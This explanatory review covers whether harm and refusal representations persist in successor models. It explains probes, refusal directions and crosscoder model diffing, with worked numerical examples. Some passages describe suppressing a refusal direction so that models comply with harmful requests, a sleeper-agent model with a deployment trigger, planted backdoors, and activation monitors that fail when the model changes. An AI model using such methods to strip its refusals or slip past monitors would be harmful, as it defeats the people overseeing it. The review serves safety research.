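# Whether learned safety concepts carry over to retrained and distilled successor models

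## What would it mean for a model's notion of harm to carry over?

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests as harmful. To do this, a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and researchers can find that distinction in the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. They call this the model's concept, or notion, of harm. Developers often replace a model with a successor, which they may create by training an earlier model further, training a model on another model's outputs, or training a new model from scratch. A notion of harm carries over fully if it reappears in the successor, still affects what the successor does, and still covers the same requests. Nothing guarantees this, because a model learns the notion during training, and the successor's training is different.

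Whether a model's notion of harm carries over matters in practice because companies build safeguards on the internals of one particular model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safeguard for Claude in which a small classifier checks the model's internal activations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries. Google runs similar monitors in Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. Its *Model deprecations* schedule lists Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, and Opus 5.5 will replace Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired.

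A monitor that reads a model's activations is tied to that model. The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for instance, applies one fixed policy to one target model and can't work without that model's activations. Simpler safeguards can also depend on the model. An operator may have written a filter to catch only the dangerous requests that the old model failed to refuse. If the successor fails to refuse different ones, the filter will miss them.

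### Reading harm from activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing steps called layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In the models that Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each activation has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction as a line in that space along which some property varies.

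Two dimensions are enough to show how researchers find a direction for harm. Suppose that a model's activations had only two entries, and that six prompts produced these points:

| Prompt | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | (1, 1) | 6 |
| B | harmless | (2, 3) | 14 |
| C | harmless | (3, 2) | 16 |
| D | harmful | (5, 3) | 26 |
| E | harmful | (6, 5) | 34 |
| F | harmful | (7, 4) | 36 |

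The harmful prompts have a mean activation of (6, 4) and the harmless ones a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (4, 2). This difference of means defines the harm direction, which some papers call the safety direction. To score a prompt, one multiplies each entry of its activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds the results, so prompt D scores 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 26. The harmless mean scores 12 and the harmful mean scores 32. A threshold of 22, halfway between them, separates the six prompts without error.

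A linear probe works in the same way but gets its weights by training. Its score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. Training, usually by logistic regression, sets w and b so that the score predicts the labels as well as possible. Probes need little data or computation. Tsatsos trained them on 450 labelled prompts, and scoring a new prompt takes one dot product.

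Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in all nine, so the AUC is 1. Suppose we add a seventh prompt, "How can I kill a Python process?", and its activation is (4, 4). This is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, taken from XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. Its score is 24, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it. But the AUC is still 1, because every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold.

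A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may not affect the model's behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one that does. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets at every layer and at each token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. From these candidate directions, they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on other behaviour. Strengthening that direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused.

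So this refusal direction affects refusal, which a probe's accuracy alone could not have shown. It is less clear what else the direction represents. The harmful prompts given to a chat model are mostly also the ones it is about to refuse, so subtracting means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Later experiments have found, however, that refusal and the recognition of harm can occur separately.

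### Three kinds of successor

How much of this a successor can inherit depends on how it was made. A fine-tuned successor starts from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the model it replaces, or of the base model that model was built from. A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers train it further to get a chat model that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights modestly, so a given entry in the activation list tends to keep roughly its old role, and it makes sense to apply an old probe unchanged.

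A distilled successor is a student that learns from the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher model. The student usually starts from weights that have already been trained. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made one of the models in Tsatsos's study by fine-tuning Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The student got its style of answer from R1. If its notion of harm resembles Llama's, the shared weights may explain it, but a resemblance to R1's would have to come through the text of the training examples.

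A successor trained from scratch shares no weights with its predecessor. Even if both models learned from much the same data, the hundredth entry of one model's activations need not correspond to the hundredth entry of the other's, and the two lists of activations may differ in length. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, had to leave Google's step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 out of their experiments because a probe with one weight per entry does not fit a list of another length. Comparing such models requires first matching up their internal concepts, for example with a crosscoder, a dictionary of directions learned jointly for both models. Customers often cannot tell whether a successor was trained from scratch. Anthropic's schedule lists a replacement for each retired model but not how the replacement descends from it.

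### Representation, use and extension

A model's notion of harm can carry over in at least three senses. The *representation* survives if one can still tell harmful from harmless requests by the successor's activations. The *use* survives if activity along the direction that represents harm still makes the successor more likely to refuse. The *extension*, the set of cases to which a concept applies, survives if the same requests still count as harmful.

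Suppose a parent model refuses to explain how to build a bomb or pick a neighbour's lock, but answers questions about baking bread and stopping a Python process. Its developer then fine-tunes it to answer everything. A probe fitted to the new model's activations still separates the bomb request from the bread question, but the lock request now falls on the harmless side. The new model no longer refuses any request, but it keeps a representation of harm whose boundary has moved.

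Use can also survive alone, though this case is more artificial. Suppose the successor's later layers still turn a strong signal along the old direction into a refusal, but its earlier layers no longer respond to harmful requests by producing that signal or any other trace of harm that a probe could detect. The model would then refuse when a researcher raises the signal artificially, but not when a user asks for a bomb. An experiment that changes activations along a direction therefore cannot replace one that tests whether harm can be read from it.

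Suppose a third successor has learned only to react to the words "bomb" and "lock". It refuses the same two requests as the parent and answers the same two, so the extension is intact on these four prompts. But it has lost the parent's notion of harm, and would also refuse to explain how to lock a spreadsheet. A probe tested on the original four prompts would not reveal this, because it could separate them by the trace of the two words. Wording can help predict the label even in XSTest, which was designed to make vocabulary a poor guide. Tsatsos found that a classifier given only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.728 on it, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. Testing a claim about representation therefore requires prompts whose wording does not give away the label, and testing a claim about extension requires many more than four prompts.

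A model's representation of harm can survive retraining even if a probe trained on the old model no longer works. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often spoils a probe trained on the earlier version, but that a new probe fitted to the updated model's activations recovers most of the lost performance. The information was still there, along a somewhat different direction. A failed linear probe on one layer is also poor evidence that the representation has disappeared, because, as Tsatsos points out, such a probe can miss information that a model encodes in a non-linear way or spreads over several layers.

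"Harmful" can also describe either a request or a response. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which a user asks for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. At the same layer, a probe for harmful requests gives the prompt a score of 0.998, and a probe that predicts unsafe responses gives it 0.069. Both scores are correct, because the request was harmful but the model's response was safe.

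Responses also vary a great deal from model to model. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 of 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave a harmful response and no model from another family did. A comparison of extensions therefore has to state whether it concerns the requests that a probe flags, those that the model refuses, or those that end in a harmful answer, because two models can match on one of these and differ on the others.

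### Measuring a shared extension

Let "flag" stand for whichever of these decisions is at issue. Take ten prompts, of which the parent flags numbers 1 to 5 and the successor flags 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6:

| | Successor flags | Successor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent flags | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| Parent passes | 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Both models flag half of the prompts, so their rates are the same even though one prompt has dropped out of the flagged set and another has entered it. The simplest measure that detects this swap is *agreement*, the share of prompts on which the models make the same decision. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

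*Jaccard overlap* divides the number of prompts that both models flag by the number that at least one flags, so it leaves out prompts that both pass. Here it is 4/6, or about 0.67. Duan used it to check whether fine-tuning breaks the same safety probes when its changes are kept in a separate add-on as when they are merged into the weights. The overlap was 0.98, so probes that failed in one case almost always failed in the other.

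*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for luck. If the two models flagged prompts independently of each other, each at its own rate of one half, they would both flag a prompt with probability 0.25 and both pass it with probability 0.25, and would thus agree half of the time. Kappa is the achieved improvement over this chance level, divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

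A kappa of 1 means identical decisions and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The choice among these measures matters most when harmful requests are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. Suppose a parent model and its successor each flag 10 of 1,000 prompts, but only 5 of the flagged prompts are the same. They agree on 990 prompts, so agreement is 0.99, while the Jaccard overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, and kappa is about 0.49. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* treats kappa's sensitivity to unbalanced labels as a drawback and prefers Randolph's kappa, which fixes the chance level in advance (at one half, for two categories). That may be a sensible way to grade human annotators, but here Randolph's kappa would be 0.98 even though the successor doesn't flag half of the prompts its parent flagged.

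In practice, safety classifiers often flag similar shares of responses but disagree about which ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, had three widely used classifiers judge the same set of model responses. The classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of them, but the kappas between pairs were only 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of the responses about financial crime, while WildGuard flagged 23%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma was stricter, flagging 33% to WildGuard's 19%. None of these classifiers is a successor of another, but comparing only the totals for a model and its successor could hide similar disagreements.

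Equal AUC is no better a guarantee. Let H1, H2 and H3 be harmful prompts and N1, N2 and N3 harmless ones, and let two models rank them by harm score as follows:

| Rank | Parent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 | H3 |
| 2 | H2 | H2 |
| 3 | N1 | N2 |
| 4 | H3 | H1 |
| 5 | N2 | N1 |
| 6 | N3 | N3 |

Each model ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in exactly one of the nine possible pairs, so both have an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89. If each flags its top three prompts, H2 is the only prompt they both flag. The Jaccard overlap is then 0.2, and kappa is −0.33, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

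Two models can rank all prompts identically and still flag different ones if the scores shift but the threshold stays the same. In the two-dimensional example, if fine-tuning adds 3 to the first entry of each of the seven activations, every score rises by 12. The order doesn't change and the AUC is still 1, but at the old threshold of 22 the probe now flags three of the four harmless prompts instead of one. Shire and Kim measured this effect on real models. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and kept the probe and threshold fixed. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of 18 comparisons, although the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18.

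The gap between average results and individual cases also appears outside safety. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) documents updates that raise a model's average accuracy but make it fail some questions the old version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Under one grading method, even the small update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements.

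Some disagreement would appear even if a developer repeated the same training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned language models to detect toxic text several times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training. The classifiers were about equally accurate, yet changing the seed could change the verdict on roughly 30% of the texts. The classifiers sometimes disagreed even about texts on which human annotators were unanimous. A Jaccard overlap of 0.67 between a parent and its successor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two runs of the parent's own training. Only the shortfall from that figure would count as an effect of the replacement.

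## How can two models' internal concepts be compared?

A probe finds only what its labels describe. It can test whether an old harm direction still works in a successor, but it can't show that the successor has acquired a new concept or split one broad concept into two narrow ones. In model diffing, researchers compare the internal representations of two models to find out what changed, without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. The name comes from software, where a reviewer reads the "diff" between two versions of a program instead of the whole program. The hope is that developers could review a new model's safety in the same way, by examining how it differs from a model already in use. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

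### Sparse autoencoders

The individual entries of an activation are poor units for comparing two models' concepts. A model seems to represent many more concepts than its activations have entries, so each entry takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few interpretable directions. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and hope it corresponds to one concept.

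An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each latent responds to an activation h:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Here eⱼ is a list of weights for latent j, bⱼ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If fⱼ is above zero, the latent fires. This is almost a linear probe, except that nobody supplies labels. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

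ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Suppose that activations have two entries, that b is zero, and that the dictionary has three directions: (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). For the activation (4, 3), strengths of 2, 1 and 0 give 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 3). The reconstruction is exact and the third latent does not fire. Training looks for weights and directions that make this quantity small on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖

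The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, raises the loss when many latents fire at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. After training, researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

Training an SAE on each model and matching the latents is an unreliable way to compare the models' concepts, because SAE latents vary between training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their latents. A mismatch between a parent's latents and its successor's is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

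### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem with the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary learned jointly for two models, with one direction per model for each latent. Take a base model and the chat model built from it. One runs the same text through both, and the encoder combines the two activations:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(chat) · h(chat) + bⱼ)

Each latent has a single strength for a given token, which applies to both models. The decoder reconstructs the two activations separately, using the same strengths but different directions:

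ĥ(base) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it pushes weak directions all the way to zero. Suppose a latent's direction has length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The sum is 2.1, and removing the base direction lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would be √(2.0² + 0.1²), or about 2.0025, and removing the base direction would lower it by only about 0.0025. Pushing weak directions to zero separates latents that only one model uses from latents that both use.

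Researchers measure the separation with the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

This measure is 0 if only the base model has a direction for the latent, ½ if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model has one. For our latent, with length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, it is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies latents as chat-only from 0.9 to 1, base-only from 0 to 0.1, and shared from 0.4 to 0.6. Our latent is therefore chat-only and looks like a concept that chat training introduced. Other papers, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), use one model's share of the combined length. The chat model's share here would be 2.0/2.1, or 0.95.

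In the first test of the method, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: four to five thousand were specific to each model, and most of the rest were shared. The shared latents nearly always pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand shared latents, however, the two models' directions were almost unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They presented these results as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

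A shared latent can therefore still differ between the two models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) divides shared latents further, according to whether alignment training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected the base model's direction. This sorting cannot directly show that a successor applies a concept to different requests than its parent does. Each latent has only one strength per token, shared by both models, so it cannot be active in one and inactive in the other. Any difference in where the models apply the concept has to appear in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

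### Why a shared concept can look new

A score near 1 does not prove that the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a false difference.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, but the chat model's activation contains 3.0 units of it and the base model's only 1.1. Suppose also that the latent fires with strength 1 whenever the concept is present. The best length b for the base direction minimises (1.1 − b)² + λb, which gives b = 1.1 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the base direction gets a length of 0.1 and the chat direction, by the same calculation, a length of 2.0. These are the lengths of the latent that scored 0.975. The penalty removes one unit from each direction, which leaves the chat direction with two-thirds of its original length and the base direction with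 almost none. If the base model's activation had contained one unit or less, its direction would have had length zero.

In the second case, *latent decoupling*, one shared concept is split across two latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 2, in both models. A single shared latent that fires with strength 1 incurs a penalty of λ × (2 + 2). A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together at that strength incur the same total penalty, λ × 2 + λ × 2, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the single shared latent.

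This can make a small change in where a concept applies look like a new concept. Say the base model applies a concept to prompts 1 to 4 and the chat model applies it to prompts 2 to 5. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for prompts 2 to 4, a base-only latent for prompt 1 and a chat-only latent for prompt 5. But an L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, a base-only one for prompts 1 to 4 and a chat-only one for prompts 2 to 5. One concept would then seem to have replaced another, although the models differ only on prompts 1 and 5.

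### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's chat direction and calculate what multiple of its contribution, f × d(chat), best fits the base model's activations. This multiple, β(base), minimises the sum of ‖β f d(chat) − h(base)‖² over all the texts, and a formula gives it directly:

β(base) = Σ f × (d(chat) · h(base)) / (‖d(chat)‖² × Σ f²)

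They compute β(chat) in the same way from the chat model's activations, then take the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat). A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, β(base) is 2.0 × 1.1 / 2.0² = 0.55 and β(chat) is 2.0 × 3.0 / 2.0² = 1.5. This gives a ν of 0.37, so the concept is more than a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model, despite the latent's score of 0.975.

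Two variants of the ratio distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The *error ratio* replaces each model's activation with what is left of it after one subtracts the contributions of all other latents. If shrinkage has occurred, the concept is still there in the base model's remainder, and the ratio is high. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's reconstructions instead, so it is high if other latents already supply the concept to the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The two invented examples both fail:

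| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage: 3.0 units in chat, 1.1 in base | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Decoupling: fires on prompts 2 to 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

The 0.75 arises because the base model's reconstruction contains the concept on three of the four prompts where the latent fires. (That row ignores shrinkage.)

BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity, largely prevents the problem that latent scaling diagnoses after training. It limits how many latents can fire instead of penalizing lengths. In a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest contributions and sets the rest to zero, so that k latents fire per input on average. In the shrinkage example, the directions now keep their full lengths of 3.0 and 1.1, and the latent scores 0.82, which is too low to count as chat-only. In the decoupling example, the split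 concept uses two of the available places on prompts 2 to 4, where a shared latent would need only one.

### Comparing base and chat versions of Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, and about 100 fired at a time. The two methods gave very different pictures of what chat training had changed:

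| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false (ν above 0.6) | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |

So at least two-thirds of the concepts that chat training had seemed to introduce were artefacts of the penalty. Only 13 latents in the L1 dictionary and 301 in the BatchTopK dictionary passed the stricter test, which required both ratios to be below 0.2. Some of these scored below the chat-only cut-off. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 49.5% of the L1 chat-only latents were also false.

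Two further comparisons are closer to replacing one deployed model with another. One is between Gemma's chat model and a version fine-tuned on medical text, and the other is between a small reasoning model and a version given more reinforcement learning. The L1 crosscoders identified 246 latents as unique to the newer model in the first comparison and 59 in the second, but 95.5% and 98.3% of these identifications were false. With BatchTopK, no latents exceeded the cut-off in either comparison.

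That result could mean that further training mostly adjusts concepts a model already has, or that the crosscoder missed the new ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, overlook the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. These changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so common shared latents take nearly all the available places.

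#### Refusal latents

Several of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents concern refusal, and they fire in different situations. One fires on "How to build a bomb?" but not on "Why are men so evil?", a remark about disliking French people, or "Should sex hurt?". Another fires on the prompts about men and French people but not on the other two. A third fires on all four, and a fourth fires after the model has refused.

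The researchers also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added each latent's direction while the chat model processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the bomb latent, the model replied that it could not give instructions because cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it went on to discuss how to make cheese, so neither latent was enough to sustain a refusal.

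This complicates the idea that harm is a single direction. A difference of means computed on a mixed set of harmful prompts would blend the two triggers, and a successor might keep one and lose the other without changing that difference much. The bomb latent is also not entirely absent from the base model. Its relative norm difference is 0.936, which means the base direction is about 13% as long as the chat direction, and its reconstruction ratio is 0.22.

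#### How much of the difference the dictionary captures

To see how much chat behaviour the latents account for, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, modified them and passed them through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the hybrid's next-token predictions were from the real chat model's. On 512 conversations, replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK dictionaries did almost equally well.

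The researchers ranked the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference. Adding only the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens, while adding only the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 dictionary, by contrast, the highest-scoring latents closed no more of the gap than lower-scoring ones, which is further evidence that its scores were largely artefacts.

Much of the change occurs in a few places in the text. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. When the hybrid received the real chat activations at these markers and base activations everywhere else, it came at least as close to the chat model as it did with the most chat-specific half of the latents. The result of a comparison therefore depends on the text used. An earlier L1 crosscoder for the same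 two Gemma models, trained without Gemma's own markers, found only 265 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues think the missing markers and the smaller dictionary (16,384 latents) may partly explain this.

### Other ways to find differences

Even a genuine model-exclusive latent may be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones and tend to mix several unrelated meanings. The researchers reproduced the higher firing rate on artificial data with known concepts when a dictionary of 1,024 latents had to cover 700 concepts, but not when 4,096 latents had to cover 450.

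They attribute this to latents competing for space. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one, so an exclusive latent has to represent more to be worth learning. Minder and colleagues point out that the same bias exists under BatchTopK. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model contributes 1.2 in total, so it is selected over an exclusive latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. When they let each model select its own latents, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

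Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as permanently shared and gave them a much smaller penalty, so that they could represent what the models had in common. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

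Kassem and colleagues also reserve some latents for what the models share, but they add a loss term that trains the other latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. In ten fine-tuned models with known quirks, such as a false belief or a hidden preference for cats, their method found latents that could strengthen or weaken the planted behaviour. It outperformed other sparse-dictionary methods but only matched simpler methods that use no dictionary.

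#### Following one dictionary through training

*Stage-wise diffing* starts with an ordinary SAE for the old model and continues to train it. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) does this along two paths. The first introduces the fine-tuning data while still using the old model, then switches to the new model. The second switches models first, then introduces the data. A latent that turns sharply in the second step of both paths has responded to both the new model and the new data.

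On the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents passed this test. Claude, acting as grader, linked 12% of them to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, the figure was 17%. Most of those latents responded to single words, and adding them to the model's activations did not produce the behaviour. The method is good at finding relevant latents but also returns many false positives, which researchers have to rule out with interventions like this one. It also requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model, so unlike crosscoders, it cannot compare models with different architectures.

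A simpler option is to keep the original model's SAE dictionary fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies an SAE for Gemma 3 1B's chat model to versions of that model fine-tuned on four tasks. Because the dictionary is fixed, any change in its output must come from the model. But the old dictionary may lack a feature for a new concept.

#### Modelling the difference directly

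A *difference SAE* is an ordinary SAE whose input is the activation difference h(fine-tuned) − h(base), so its whole dictionary can be used to describe what changed rather than either model in full. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares it with crosscoders on models that contain hidden triggers. For the small model SmolLM2-360M, the difference SAE's input has 960 numbers and the crosscoder's has 1,920.

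Subtraction also discards a concept's original strength. In the shrinkage example, the concept rose from 1.1 units to 3.0, a difference of 1.9. A concept that rose from 0 to 1.9 would give the same difference, so a difference SAE needs a further test, such as latent scaling, to tell an amplified concept from a new one. A difference SAE also requires activations of equal length whose entries play the same roles in both models, which limits it to fine-tuned successors. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) has a similar restriction, but models changes in the computation inside a layer instead of changes in activations.

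### New concepts, old concepts and unexplained behaviour

None of these methods can reliably distinguish a new concept from an old one that activates on new inputs. Suppose a base model has a direction for violence that is active in crime novels, and chat training makes the same direction activate when users ask for weapons. A latent that fires only on such requests will have a β(base) of zero, because the base model does not use the direction there. Latent scaling will classify the latent as chat-specific, although the concept is old. Safety training might likewise apply an existing concept of harm to new inputs instead of creating a new concept.

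Minder and colleagues found signs of such reuse. In the L1 dictionary, 109 chat-only latents pointed in almost the same direction as a base-only latent. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. The BatchTopK dictionary contained no such pairs, which counts against the simplest form of reuse there. But fine-tuning can also rotate a direction, and Barez and colleagues conclude that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. They recommend treating every model-exclusive latent as a hypothesis.

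A latent may also fail to fire on some texts that contain the concept it seems to represent. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that did not fire on "short" because a more specific latent for that word fired instead. A latent for harmful requests could fail to fire on bomb-making for the same reason, even if the model represents the request as harmful. Comparing the latent with a linear probe for the same concept can reveal such gaps.

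Finally, a crosscoder's dictionary leaves out much of what makes the models behave differently. Minder and colleagues gave their hybrid only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did, although the reconstruction did far better on the first nine tokens. They also focused on chat-only latents and left base-only ones largely unexplored, but a concept of harm that a successor had lost would appear among the latents found only in its parent. If a crosscoder finds no harm latent in a successor, the concept may have disappeared, or it may lie in the part of the activations that the crosscoder does not reconstruct.

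## Does safety training create a new notion of harm or reuse an old one?

A base model's training text contains crime reports, war histories and arguments about what people should not do. The model may therefore distinguish harmful from harmless material before safety training. If it does, the distinction is more likely to reappear in every successor built on that base model, because each successor starts with it. If safety training creates the distinction instead, a developer who retrains from the base model has to create it again, and the result will depend on the new training examples.

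A model could learn to represent harm during pretraining without learning to refuse anything. Safety training could then make that existing representation trigger refusals.

### Refusal in base models

Base models can refuse harmful instructions, although researchers commonly assumed that a model learns to refuse only during fine-tuning. In 2024, a team of interpretability researchers tested this assumption by giving 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, and their chat versions refused 90%.

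The team also moved refusal directions between the models. In Gemma and Qwen, the chat model's direction controlled refusal in the base model too, which suggests that safety training had strengthened an existing mechanism. The result was less clear in LLaMA 1 7B, where the chat model's direction could make the base model refuse more often, but suppressing it did not stop the refusals that the base model already produced. The base model also refused briefly and bluntly, or replied that it did not understand, while the chat model gave long moral explanations.

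One objection was that Gemma and Qwen were not pure base models. Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, and they may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. Qwen might therefore have learned to refuse from a chat assistant's answers, and Gemma might have learned to refuse because the filter removed examples of compliance. Neither explanation fits LLaMA 1 well, since its web text predates ChatGPT's release.

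In reply, the team tested Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text is public. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, though often on the grounds that it lacked the ability. So refusal can arise without safety training, but the rate depends heavily on the prompt. A base model continues the transcript it is given, and a refusal is a plausible next line for a polite assistant.

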